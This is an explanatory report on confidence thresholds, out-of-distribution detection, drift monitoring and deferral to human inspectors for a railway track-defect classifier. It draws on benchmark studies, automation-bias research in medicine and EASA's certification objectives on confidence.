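Here $f(x)$ stands for the image's features, $\mu_c$ for the average features of class $c$, and $\Sigma$ for the spread of the features within classes. This method fails when the network never learned the features that distinguish a new class from the classes it was trained on. Li, Lu and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested whether the Mahalanobis distance could pick out dogs. The AUROC was 0.537, barely better than chance, because the network gave dogs nearly the same features as cats.

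The energy score uses the logits, as softmax does, but keeps information that softmax discards:

$$\text{energy score} = \log \sum_k e^{z_k}$$

The earlier image with logits of 4, 1 and 0 has a softmax score of 0.94 and an energy score of 4.07. If all three logits were 4 lower, the softmax score would still be 0.94, but the energy score would be 0.07. A low energy score indicates that no class fits well. However, the black paint stripe would get a high energy score because it produces large logits.

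Another approach trains a separate model to estimate an image's density, meaning how common such an image is among familiar ones, but this can also mislead. If a measurement averages 0 on familiar images and 2 on unfamiliar ones, with the same spread, values of −2 and 2 are equally rare among familiar images, but only 2 suggests an unfamiliar one. Li, Lu and colleagues found cases in which a density model that fitted the familiar images less well was better at detecting unfamiliar ones.

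Checks on internal activations use several layers of the network. The GRAM method compares statistics of these activations with those from training. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) builds boxes around the activations in the layers it monitors. Other methods, such as ASH, remove or rescale some activations before computing an energy score.

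Recent results for detectors of unfamiliar images depend heavily on how closely those images resemble familiar ones. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) tested 21 detectors with EVA02-L, a network that classifies 91.5% of ImageNet correctly. They set each detector's threshold to accept 95% of familiar images and counted the unfamiliar images it also accepted.

| Unfamiliar images | Share accepted with the best detector |
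|---|---:|
| Plants from iNaturalist | 1.2% |
| OpenImage-O, a varied collection | 5.8% |
| NINCO, checked to exclude familiar classes | 16.9% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 65.0% |

The last set contains 655 ImageNet pictures that belong to none of ImageNet's classes. One, which had been labelled as an electric ray, shows a fish called a Denison barb. The figures are somewhat optimistic because Rozumnyi and colleagues picked the best detector for each set after seeing the results. The 95% setting would also make the railway reject 50,000 familiar images a year.

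Rozumnyi and colleagues also tested models that match images to words. A language model suggested names of similar things outside the known classes, and adding these names reduced the share accepted to 51% at best. Using the correct names of the unfamiliar objects reduced it to 6%. The railway could therefore benefit from listing objects and defects that its classifier does not cover, but nobody can list them all.

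A detector that works with one network may fail with another. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 versions of ResNet-50 in *One Model, Many Behaviors* and found that ASH was among the best on average. On Swin-T, a transformer, *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports an average AUROC of 45% for ASH, which is worse than chance, and 82% for the plain softmax score. Krumpl and colleagues also found that training a network to be more accurate than the standard ResNet-50 tended to make detection slightly worse. The railway should therefore retest its detector whenever the supplier retrains the classifier.

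### Unfamiliar images and wrong answers

Detecting unfamiliar images and detecting wrong answers are separate tasks, because a classifier can correctly label an image of a wet rail even if its training data contained none, and it can mislabel a faint crack of a familiar kind. Krumpl and colleagues measured both. The figures are AUROCs averaged over all 56 networks.

| Detector | Right against wrong answers, familiar images | Unfamiliar images against familiar ones answered rightly | Unfamiliar images against familiar ones answered wrongly |
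|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Softmax score | 84.8% | 90.7% | 67.7% |
| Distance to nearest training images | 63.2% | 89.1% | 84.0% |
| GRAM | 50.0% | 89.7% | 89.7% |

GRAM separates unfamiliar images from familiar ones equally well whether or not the classifier answered the familiar ones correctly, but it is no better than chance at detecting wrong answers. The softmax score detects wrong answers well but often confuses difficult familiar images with unfamiliar ones. A railway that replaced its confidence threshold with GRAM would fail to flag many cracks that the classifier had misread.

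Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, propose that a classifier answer only if each of two scores is above its own threshold. On ImageNet, adding a Mahalanobis score to the softmax score reduced the average selective error, which counts every accepted unfamiliar image as an error, from 9.8% to 7.7% when the unfamiliar images were very different from the familiar ones. When they were similar, the error fell only from 24.1% to 22.6%. These results use the best thresholds for each test set, so adding a second score could not have increased the error.

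A fairer test uses thresholds chosen in advance. Li, Sha and colleagues chose theirs with CIFAR-10 photographs as the unfamiliar images, then replaced the photographs with handwritten digits for the test. Using two scores still did better than using softmax alone, with 26.0 points against 24.4 on a measure that combines accuracy and coverage. But the best thresholds for the digits would have given 31.9, and the best softmax threshold was 0.37, not the chosen 0.93. Thresholds chosen for one mixture of inputs may be far from the best for another.

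### Defining and monitoring the operational design domain

The railway can also check the conditions directly. Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, write the operational design domain as a table. Each row names a condition and states whether the domain includes it, its permitted range, its expected distribution and the sensor that measures it. For the track classifier, part of the table might be:

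| Condition | Status | Range | Expected distribution | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train speed | Included | 0–120 km/h | 90% of images at 60–110 km/h | Wheel sensor |
| Image brightness | Included | 60–200 out of 255 | 95% of images at 80–180 | Calculated from the image |
| Wet rail | Included | Yes or no | 10% of images, at most 20% in any month | Rain sensor on the train |
| Snow on the rail | Excluded | None | None | Weather service |

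The system checks each image against the ranges and abstains if the image falls outside them. It also has to compare the distribution of images over a longer period with the expected distribution. Every image from the rainy autumn would pass the first check, because the domain includes wet rail, so the problem would show up only in the monthly share of wet-rail images.

A table that lists both wet rail and night also permits wet rail at night, even if all the wet images in the test were taken in daylight. Cima and colleagues recall the folklore example of a tank detector that relied entirely on the time of day. The remedy is to check that the data cover combinations of conditions, such as time of day and presence of a tank. Werner and colleagues treat conditions missing from the table as irrelevant to the system and require the engineer to validate that assumption.

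Some conditions are hard to measure. For example, a weather service can report snow in the region but not on a particular rail. Cima and colleagues suggest simple measures of image quality, such as brightness, contrast and the amount of fine variation in the pixels. They warn against brightening a dark image until it passes a check on these measures, because the brightened image may still lack the detail of a properly lit one.

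An unexpected distribution of brightness proves that the images have changed, but these checks cannot rule out a change when the distribution is normal. A learned detector can cover more kinds of change, but Cima and colleagues argue that if a monitor has to become very complex, engineers could probably build a more reliable system by putting that complexity into the main component. They are more sceptical of guards than Bloomfield and Rushby, and point out that even a perfect monitor can only detect failures, not make the classifier do its job.

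### Monitoring when true labels are late or missing

A crew inspects rails that the classifier labels "cracked", so the railway soon learns whether those labels were right. It may never find out whether a rail labelled "sound" was sound. The railway therefore needs some measures that do not depend on knowing a rail's true condition, and it also needs to inspect some of the rails labelled "sound".

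Each day, the railway can record the abstention rate, the distribution of scores and the share of images in each class, separately for each line and camera. Rabanser and Papernot recommend statistical tests that compare the features of recent inputs with those of earlier ones. But with enough images, such a test will detect differences too small to matter. The railway should also look into an unusually low abstention rate, because snow-filled cracks that score high for "sound" would lower it.

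The railway can measure actual errors by auditing a random sample of answered images each month, with inspectors labelling them without seeing the classifier's answers. Suppose it wants to detect a tripling of the selective error from 0.67% to 2%. A sample of 1,000 would normally contain about seven errors. If the railway raises an alarm at 13 or more, it has about a 2% chance of a false alarm in a normal month, or roughly one every four years, and a 96% chance of detecting a tripled error rate in a given month. With a sample of 300 and an alarm at five or more errors, the chance of a false alarm rises to 5% and the chance of detection falls to 72%.

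This audit would almost never find a missed defect. Even if the classifier missed 500 a year, ten times its limit, they would make up only one in 1,800 of its 900,000 answers. The railway would have to audit about 5,400 answers for a 95% chance of finding at least one. The second inspection is a better source of evidence about misses. If it catches 90% of them, it should find about 45 a year when the classifier is exactly at its limit, or just under four a month. An alarm set to go off at nine in a month would give a false alarm in about 1.5% of months at that limit. If the miss rate tripled, it would go off in 79% of months.

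| Measure | Normal value | Alarm limit |
|---|---:|---:|
| Daily abstention rate on one line | 10% | Below 4% or above 25% |
| Daily share of scores above 0.95 | 85% | Below 70% or above 93% |
| Monthly share of wet rail | 10% | Above 20% |
| Errors in a monthly audit of 1,000 answers | 7 | 13 |
| Monthly misses found by the second inspection | Up to 4 | 9 |

The railway should base the first two limits on records from past seasons, because weather affects many images at once and makes daily counts vary much more than they would if abstentions were independent. With independent abstentions, the count for the whole network would stay between about 227 and 321 on nearly every day, but limits that tight would raise alarms constantly in practice. After an alarm, the railway can treat all answers from the affected line as abstentions until an audit finds the cause.

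### When fog withholds a whole night's images

Cima and colleagues distinguish two kinds of error in a series of images. One comes from a quirk of the network, so a slightly different next image may be classified correctly. The other comes from conditions that were rare in training or are inherently difficult, so the next image will probably be hard to classify too. Abstentions can arise in the same two ways.

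The track classifier abstains on 100,000 images a year, an average of 274 a day. If the railway takes 1,370 images every night, and fog makes the classifier abstain on all of them 20 nights a year, those nights account for 27,400 abstentions. The rest of the year then averages about 205 a day, and the yearly rate is still 10%.

A fallback sized for the average can check 274 images a day. On a day with a foggy night, it receives about 1,470 and leaves nearly 1,200 unchecked. On an ordinary day it can check only 69 extra images, so clearing that backlog takes more than 17 days. Five foggy nights in a row would create a backlog of about 6,000 images, which would take almost three months to clear, and trains could run over a dangerous crack while its image waited to be checked.

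The railway should therefore test its fallback against the worst night it expects. It could photograph the line again once the fog lifts, or impose a speed limit until it has checked the images. Either measure would let it manage with fewer inspectors than the worst night would otherwise require, but would reduce the service.

### Guarantees that allow for shift

The simplest way to adapt a guarantee is to reweight the test results. If half of the images in use will show wet rail, the engineer counts each wet test image five times and each dry one 0.56 times. This gives the selective error of 1.95% without any new labels. The estimate is less certain than the unweighted one because the 30 errors on wet rail dominate it. The 9,000 answers give about as much information as 3,200 equally weighted ones.

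Reweighting assumes that the correct class for an image has not changed, and that the engineer knows how much more or less common each condition has become. It also requires test images from every condition in use. If the test set has no images of snow, for example, no weighting can correct for that. Rabanser and Papernot list reweighting as one remedy for shift, along with retraining on images from the new conditions and methods that adjust the classifier while it runs. These alternatives may restore accuracy, but they also change the classifier, so the railway would have to retest its threshold.

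If conditions can shift in any way, no method can guarantee a low error while answering every input. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) explains that a guarantee then requires either assumptions about the structure of the problem or the option to abstain. It applies abstention to programs that learn by imitating an expert and can stop in unfamiliar situations. For classifiers, the PQ learning framework (2020) uses unlabelled inputs from the new conditions to decide where to abstain. PQ learning still assumes that the rule connecting inputs to correct classes stays the same, so it would not cover a defect that fits none of the classes.

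Experiments show how much such caution can reduce coverage. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) tests abstention rules for classifiers built on language models. Its own rule can switch to a stricter threshold certified on data with a stand-in shift, but this helps only if the real shift is similar. With a 10% error limit and 90% statistical assurance, one model using this rule answered a third of the shifted inputs and was wrong on 5.2% of those on average. The rule still broke the limit in four of 27 tests, while a valid guarantee would allow about three. A simpler rule broke it in five, too small a difference to show that the new rule is better. With a 5% limit, rules certified only on unshifted data answered almost none of the shifted inputs.

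A related framework, testable distribution shift, lets the system reject an entire set of inputs instead of judging each one. The railway could similarly send every image from a foggy night to the fallback, including those with high scores.

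## Handing withheld cases to people

The simplest fallback for a withheld track image is to have an inspector look at the same photograph. This helps only if the inspector is right more often than the classifier, whose withheld answers were right for 560 of the 1,000 images in the test. If the inspector also got 560 right, the railway would have the same 500 errors in total as it would without abstention, and it would also have to pay for the reviews.

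### How accurate the reviewer has to be

Suppose a wrong answer costs $C$ and a review costs $f$. If the withheld answers are right with probability $a$ and the reviewer with probability $r$, review pays when

$$(1-r)\,C + f < (1-a)\,C, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad r > a + \frac{f}{C}.$$

*A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) states the same rule in general terms: consulting an expert is worthwhile when the expected reduction in loss exceeds the penalty for consulting. If a wrong answer loses 10 points and a review loses 1, the inspector has to be right on more than 66% of the withheld images. The required accuracy rises with the score.

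| Score | Withheld images | Classifier right | Accuracy the inspector must exceed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.40–0.50 | 100 | 35% | 45% |
| 0.50–0.60 | 200 | 40% | 50% |
| 0.60–0.70 | 200 | 50% | 60% |
| 0.70–0.80 | 200 | 62.5% | 72.5% |
| 0.80–0.90 | 300 | 73% | 83% |

An inspector who was right on 75% of the images in every row would be worth the cost on the first 700 images but not on the last 300.

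The threshold should also be lower if the inspector makes mistakes. Chow's rule gave 0.9 by assuming that each abstention carries a penalty of 1 point, which is true only if the inspector is always right. An inspector who is right 95% of the time adds an average of half a point to that penalty, which lowers the threshold for a calibrated score to 0.85. At 80% accuracy, the threshold falls to 0.7.

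The railway has to test its inspectors on withheld defects, just as it tests the classifier, because average accuracy is not enough for safety. If, as before, the classifier abstains on 60% of defects, 3,000 of the year's 5,000 reach the inspector. Missing 1% of those would use up 30 of the 50 misses the railway allows, and missing 5% would mean 150 misses, three times the allowance.

People's accuracy on ordinary images is a poor guide to their accuracy on withheld ones, because the withheld images tend to be harder for people too. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, studied a model that looks for animals in photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti. In an earlier project, individual volunteers had been right on 96% of the photographs. For the study, 198 people recruited online judged 80 photographs on which the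 model had abstained. Without any information from the model, they were right on only 58%. The two groups were different people, and the experimenters had chosen the 80 photographs so that the model was wrong on half.

Even so, the results are discouraging. Without seeing the model's answer, participants were right on 66.3% of the photographs the model had classified correctly and 50.5% of those it had misclassified. Over the whole test set, the model would have been right on 57.7% of the photographs it withheld. On a set with that mix of correct and incorrect classifications, the participants would have been right on about 60%. That gain of about two percentage points is too small to justify a review if a review is counted as a tenth as bad as an error.

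### How many reviewers

At 30 seconds an image, reviewing 1,000 withheld images takes about 8.3 hours. The railway's 100,000 abstentions a year would need 833 hours of review, or 2.3 hours a day, so one part-time inspector could manage the average load. On the day with a foggy night, the inspector would have about 1,470 images to review, which would take more than 12 hours.

The time saved is easy to exaggerate because the images the classifier answers are mostly the easy ones. Reviewing all one million images at 30 seconds each would take 8,333 hours, so the classifier appears to save 90% of the work. But if a person needs only five seconds for each image it answers, full manual review takes about 2,080 hours and the saving is 60%. Bondi and colleagues estimate that their system would cut a month's reviewing from 302 hours to 3. The 302 hours allows ten seconds for each of 109,000 photographs,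 although they estimate that an easy one takes one second. Counting the easy ones at one second each would reduce the 302 hours to about 33.

Reviewers also miss more as they tire. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) uses data on radiologists whose recall, the share of cancers they found, fell from 78% to 66% over 100 mammograms read without a break. By the end, they were missing about 50% more cancers. Inspectors take 50 minutes to review 100 track images, so the railway should probably divide the daily 274 into several short sessions. It could also slip photographs of known defects into the queue to measure how often inspectors miss them in normal work.

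If the review team's size is fixed, the threshold may depend on how many cases the team can read. Hendrickx and colleagues mention a breast tumour classifier whose designers chose its thresholds to limit manual effort. A railway could do the same only if the resulting threshold still kept missed defects within the railway's limit.

### Learning to defer

A fixed threshold does not account for which images the reviewer is good at. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, proposed learning to defer, in which the system compares the expected error of the model with that of the person on each case. In their example, a model is poor at recognising melanomas without pigment. If the doctor is even worse at these, the model should answer despite its uncertainty.

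Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, show that the lowest error comes from handing over input $x$ when

$$\max_k P(Y = k \mid x) \;\le\; P(M = Y \mid x),$$

where $Y$ is the true class and $M$ the expert's answer. The left side is the model's chance of being right and the right side is the expert's. If a review has a cost, the system subtracts $f/C$ from the right side. Madras and colleagues prove that a fixed threshold is the special case in which the expert is equally good on every input.

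Suppose two track images have the same calibrated score of 0.7. One shows an unusual fastener, which inspectors identify correctly 98% of the time, and the other shows a blurred line, on which they are right 72% of the time. If a review counts as a tenth as bad as an error, the system should hand over an image when its score is below the inspectors' accuracy minus 0.1. The thresholds are then 0.88 for the fastener and 0.62 for the blurred line, so the system hands over the fastener and answers the blurred line itself. A fixed threshold of 0.9 would hand over both.

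The second decision shows a weakness of the method for safety work. It picks the better of two judges even when neither is good enough. Neither can judge the blurred line well enough, so the railway needs another option, such as a new photograph or an ultrasound reading.

To train such a system, Mozannar and Sontag give the network one extra output, which stands for "defer". For a training image with correct class $y$ and expert answer $m$, the penalty is

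$$-\log p_y \;-\; \mathbb{1}[m = y]\,\log p_{\text{defer}}.$$

The first term rewards predicting the correct class, and the second rewards deferring to the expert, but only on images that the expert got right. Because one network learns both tasks, it can specialize in the images that the expert tends to get wrong.

The combined system was tested on CIFAR-10 photographs with a simulated expert who matched the answers of real annotators and was right 95.2% of the time. The system was right on 96.3% of the photographs, compared with 95.1% for a method that trains the classifier separately and then compares its confidence with the expert's. But it handed 48% of the photographs to the expert, compared with 21% for the other method, or about 23 extra reviews for each error avoided. If avoiding an error is worth only ten extra reviews, the other method is better. Training included no penalty for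 reviews, so it did not push the network to limit them.

Combining a good classifier with a good reviewer can also give bad results. In another of their tests, on offensive tweets, the classifier's false-alarm rate was 0.226 higher for tweets in African-American English than for others, and the simulated expert's was 0.03 higher. For a combined system that chose between them by comparing their confidence, the difference was 0.449.

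Newer methods distinguish among several reviewers. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) learns which of three groups of annotators to ask, and outperforms a rule that keeps answers scored at least 0.5 and sends the rest to a random group. A railway could similarly send fasteners to one inspector and cracks to another. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer* lets the expert's expected accuracy fall as workload rises. If such a system keeps learning in use, though, its decisions drift from the ones the certifier tested. A fixed threshold avoids that problem.

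### What the reviewer should see

An inspector's screen can show the classifier's withheld answer, a notice that the classifier abstained, both or neither. Bondi and colleagues compared these four displays, showing each participant 20 photographs per display. Participants did best with the notice alone, answering correctly 61.9% of the time, compared with 58.4% when shown neither. The researchers suspect that people concentrated harder when they knew a photograph was difficult.

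Showing the model's answer lowered people's accuracy from 60.2% to 57.8%, averaged over displays with and without the notice. Compared with no information, showing the answer alone raised accuracy by 5.1 percentage points on photographs the model got right and lowered it by 8.7 points on those it got wrong. If track inspectors reacted the same way, showing them withheld answers that are right 56% of the time would lower their accuracy by about one point. The answers would have to be right at least 63% of the time to avoid lowering accuracy.

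Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, found that even telling people that an AI has withheld its answer can do harm. They gave 259 clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, who could have any combination of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. Each clinician worked through three cases without AI and then six with it. For half the clinicians, the system withheld answers likely to mislead and displayed a message saying that the model "defers to you". The results below are for those answers, about 89% of which were wrong.

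| | No AI | Misleading answers shown | Misleading answers withheld |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Treatment decisions that were right | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the answers removed the unneeded treatments but not the missed ones. The clinicians had confirmed that an abstention expressed no opinion, yet Jabbour and colleagues suspect that some still read it as the absence of a diagnosis. Another possible reason is that clinicians thought more readily of the conditions for which the AI did show an answer. In an exploratory comparison, the share of missed treatments was 13 percentage points above the baseline among clinicians who had never used such a tool and 2 points above it among those who had.

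An inspector who took an abstention to mean "no defect found" would make the mistake the railway most wants to avoid. This danger seems greatest if the classifier judges several parts of one photograph and abstains on only some, as in the clinical study. If it gives one answer per photograph, the Serengeti experiment is the closer comparison. Either way, the notice should say that nobody has yet assessed the rail.

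### Following too much and too little

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion over contrary evidence. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers' accuracy was 79.7% when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The classifier's withheld answers are wrong 44% of the time, more often than the suggestions in the experiment, so an inspector who followed those answers as readily as the radiologists followed the suggestions would undo much of the benefit of abstention.

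Distrusting an AI's recommendation does not reliably stop people from accepting it when it is wrong. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* reports a pilot study, mostly of nurses, in which participants trusted wrong recommendations less than right ones but still accepted half of the wrong ones. The paper contrasts this result with a 2025 study of 223 dermatologists, who relied little on AI advice.

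People can also ignore a machine that is right. In ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish breast screening trial with 54,991 women, AI software replaced one of two radiologists. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports a concern that radiologists agreed with the software too often when it was wrong and too seldom when it was right. *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues) found that, among women recalled for further tests, those flagged by the AI were more likely to have cancer than those flagged by a radiologist. This would fit a panel that demanded stronger evidence before recalling women flagged by the AI.

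Low confidence scores encourage people to neglect good advice from an AI. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, asked 126 people to identify cities from photographs, first alone and then with advice from an AI that was right 70% of the time in every condition. When the AI's displayed confidence averaged 70%, people adopted 57% of its advice and their accuracy rose by 11.9 points. When it averaged 60%, they adopted 40% and gained only 6.5 points, and 29% of them noticed that the AI was underconfident. In a second experiment, the researchers told people about the miscalibration and gave feedback after each practice task. This time 76% noticed, but they also trusted the AI's answers less and kept rejecting good advice.

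*Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026) is more hopeful. Its 200 participants judged whether an AI was right from the displayed confidence score alone, and after each of 50 trials they learned whether it had been. Their accuracy rose from 62% in the first ten trials to 88% in the last ten with an underconfident AI, and from 55% to 87% with an overconfident one. Many people failed to adapt only when higher scores meant lower accuracy, where 44% failed by the study's criterion. The task was impossible without the score, so participants had no opinion of their own to fall back on. The scores also separated right from wrong answers unusually well.

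Track inspectors would seldom find out whether their own opinions were correct. An inspector who saw only the classifier's withheld answers would often find them wrong and might start to doubt its confident alarms too. The railway could counter this by sending inspectors the results of its monthly audits.

### Breast screening

RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025) describes a Dutch study that shows how abstention might work at scale. Sarah Verboom and colleagues applied an AI model to 41,469 past mammography exams from 15,522 women. For each exam, the model gave a probability of cancer and a separate measure of its uncertainty. When uncertainty was low, the model's decision stood. Otherwise, two radiologists read the exam, as is standard. The researchers chose the thresholds on half of the data and tested them on the other half.

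| | Two radiologists for every exam | AI when certain, otherwise two radiologists |
|---|---:|---:|
| Exams read by radiologists | 100% | 61.9% |
| Cancers detected per 1,000 exams | 6.7 | 6.6 |
| Women recalled per 1,000 exams | 23.9 | 23.6 |

The difference in detection is about two cancers in the test half. The AI's AUROC was 0.96 on exams where it was certain and 0.87 on the rest, so the uncertainty measure separated easier exams from harder ones. On the certain exams, the AI detected 85.4% of cancers and the two radiologists 88.9%. Younger women with dense breasts were more likely to get an uncertain result. Cancer was no more common in the uncertain exams (8.6 per 1,000) than in the certain ones (9.8 per 1,000), so a railway should not assume that defects will be more common in its withheld images than in the rest.

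The study took the radiologists' decisions from records made between 2003 and 2018, when they read every exam and no AI was involved. In practice, they would receive only the uncertain exams and would know it. Jabbour and colleagues' results suggest that this could change how they read. Verboom calls for a prospective trial.

Large prospective trials have so far tested a more cautious arrangement. In Sweden's MASAI trial, radiologists still read the exams, but AI assigned about 90% of them to one reader instead of two. According to *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence*, the trial covered 80,033 women and cut reading work by 44.3%. Screening detected 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without, while the false-positive rate stayed at 1.5%. This is good evidence that AI can direct radiologists' effort, but not that it can safely decide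 cases alone.

### Whether to show the score

Neither experiment on withheld cases showed people a numerical score for those cases, so the arguments about showing one rest mostly on studies in which people saw the AI's answer every time. The evidence for showing a score includes *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), which found that low scores made clinicians agree less with the AI and take longer over a diagnosis. That paper also cites a study in which pilots who saw live confidence figures were less likely to follow the system blindly. Li and Steyvers's results suggest that people can learn to correct a biased score if they get quick feedback.

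If a low score lengthened each review from 30 to 40 seconds, reviewing 1,000 images would take 11 hours instead of 8.3. The raw score can also mislead inspectors wherever the classifier is overconfident. A score means little to inspectors unless they also see the classifier's answer, and showing them the answer brings back the risk of automation bias.

One compromise is to have the inspector record a judgement first, with only the notice on the screen. If the inspector says "sound" and the withheld answer was a defect, the system reveals that answer and prompts the inspector to look again. It could show the measured frequency, such as "right on 73 of 100 similar images", instead of the raw score.

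The railway could go further and send a crew whenever either the inspector or the classifier reports a defect. *Optimizing AI-assisted decision-making in mammography screening* tested a similar rule that combined the radiologist's and the AI's decisions on uncertain mammograms. The share of cancers detected rose from 54.8% for unaided radiologists to 83.9%, and the share of healthy women cleared from 83.6% to 91.1%. The second increase is surprising because letting either one raise an alarm should add false alarms, so part of the gain probably has another source. On the railway, such a rule would catch some defects that tired inspectors miss, but it would also send crews out for many of the classifier's wrong answers.

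The railway would need to test any of these displays with its own inspectors. When Bondi and colleagues gave their survey to two specialists who work with the Serengeti photographs, the notice helped both, but the four displays affected them somewhat differently than they affected the other participants.

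## What certification rules now ask about confidence

So far the railway has chosen its own threshold, fallback and inspector's screen. In a regulated industry, an authority can demand evidence for these choices or make some of them itself. Five questions help in comparing the rules: whether the system must output a confidence indication, whether it must have a threshold, whether it must abstain below that threshold, who sets the threshold, and whether the document is binding.

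None of the frameworks below sets a minimum confidence score for all classifiers. Aviation has the most explicit text about confidence, but it is guidance, and the binding rules planned to follow it are still proposals.

### EASA's objectives on confidence

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published Issue 02 of its Concept Paper on machine learning in March 2024. The paper covers systems that assist people (Level 1) and systems that work with people and can make some decisions automatically (Level 2). Seven of its objectives deal with confidence and monitoring. Their codes begin with EXP because EASA groups them under explainability, the information people need to understand how a system reached its results.

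| Objective | What the applicant should provide | Possible equivalent for the track classifier |
|---|---|---|
| EXP-04 | An indication of confidence in the output | The confidence score |
| EXP-05 | Monitoring of inputs against the operational design domain, by range and distribution | Checks on speed, brightness and the share of wet rail |
| EXP-06 | Monitoring of outputs against performance limits | Alarm limits on abstentions and audited errors |
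| EXP-07 | Monitoring of outputs against a specified level of confidence | Comparison of each score with 0.9 |
| EXP-08 | Records of the monitoring under EXP-05 to EXP-07 | A log entry for each image |
| EXP-18 | Training and instructions for handling the monitoring results | A procedure for withheld images |
| EXP-19 | Timely information about unsafe operating conditions | A warning that a line is in fog |

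Under EXP-04, the applicant, usually the manufacturer, should design the system to indicate its confidence "based on actual measurements or on quantification of the level of uncertainty". The track classifier's score would qualify, and the constant score of 0.95 described earlier might too, although it matches the measured accuracy but is useless for abstention. The objective does not mention calibration or ranking ability.

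The Concept Paper calls calibration important in a passage on surrogate models, which are fast models that stand in for slower simulations. It defines a calibrated model as one that produces calibrated probabilities, and a footnote cites a technology company's blog. Neither the passage nor the blog specifies how well calibrated a score has to be.

EXP-07 calls for the ability to monitor whether outputs are "within the specified operational level of confidence". This implies a threshold, which the applicant chooses. The objective does not require the system to withhold answers that fall below it. EASA anticipates that applicants will comply by having the system compute its confidence and include the result in its explanations as needed. A system that displayed "cracked, 0.6" beside a warning light would seem to comply even if it never abstained.

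The user then handles the answer according to the procedures under EXP-18, which could involve discarding it, checking it or acting on it with care. Under EXP-19, users should also learn of unsafe operating conditions early enough to correct them.

Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 reduces the track classifier's selective error from 4.4% to 0.67%. Either threshold would fit the wording of EXP-07, so other parts of the Concept Paper have to rule out the lower one. The main candidates are the safety assessment and the objectives on learning assurance, EASA's term for evidence that training has produced a model that meets its requirements. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that these objectives include tests on independent data and quantifiable bounds on how well the model handles new inputs. Werner and colleagues point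 out that no regulatory guidelines yet specify which tools and methods an applicant should use to meet them.

EASA gives more detail about records, which should show the nature, time and severity of each deviation from expected behaviour, allow an investigator to reconstruct the sequence of inputs and outputs, and reveal trends over longer periods. For the track classifier, the records should include withheld answers, because the railway needs them to count unnecessary abstentions.

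The Concept Paper suggests that users who trust a system may accept less detailed explanations, while those with little trust may want more. This advice fits poorly with the evidence on automation bias. The radiologists who followed wrong suggestions in the mammogram experiment trusted the supposed AI too much, and a shorter explanation would hardly have helped them. EASA's observation may describe what users want, but designers should not use it to decide how much explanation users need.

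### Correcting known errors without a score

An applicant can sometimes control errors without any confidence score. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this with simplified versions of a system that tells pilots how to avoid another aircraft. The horizontal version chooses among five pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn left or right.

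Engineers already have a table with the correct advice for each combination of positions, headings and other conditions, but the table for the real system is far too large. Even a version about 180 times smaller takes more than 2 gigabytes, and one recent flight management computer has 512 megabytes of memory. A neural network can compress the table, but it gets some entries wrong.

A Safety Net combines the network with a much smaller table of only the entries the network gets wrong. The system checks this table first and uses the network only if it finds no entry there. In the best designs, the network was right on at least 97% of the data, and the small table corrected the rest. The combination took up almost three orders of magnitude less space than the full table for horizontal advice, and more than one order less for vertical advice.

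This method gives correct answers at every point on a grid of possible conditions. An earlier version checked whole regions instead of single points. The tables in the demonstration are up to 10,000 times smaller than those of the full system, so the savings at full scale are uncertain. The railway could not build a Safety Net for its photographs because nobody has a list of every possible track image with its correct class.

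Christensen and colleagues say in one place that EASA's guidelines require 100% correct output, and in another that 100% correct output exceeds EASA's requirements. The second statement is more accurate for the objectives in the table above, which contain no such figure. A requirement of 100% correct output would rule out nearly every image classifier.

### From guidance to binding aviation rules

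Issue 02 is not binding, and EASA states that the document "does not constitute at this stage definitive or detailed guidance". It can still affect individual projects, because EASA can refer to it in the documents that set a product's certification terms. AI Roadmap 2.0 (2023) reports that EASA was already applying its first two concept papers to certification projects through special conditions. An applicant must meet any objective included in its special conditions.

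Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will initially accept only machine learning trained offline on labelled examples, and only outside the two most critical assurance levels, A and B. EASA does not lower the assurance level just because the learned component is a small part of a larger system. Bloomfield and Rushby are less strict and would let engineers place less trust in a learned component if they surround it with good enough guards.

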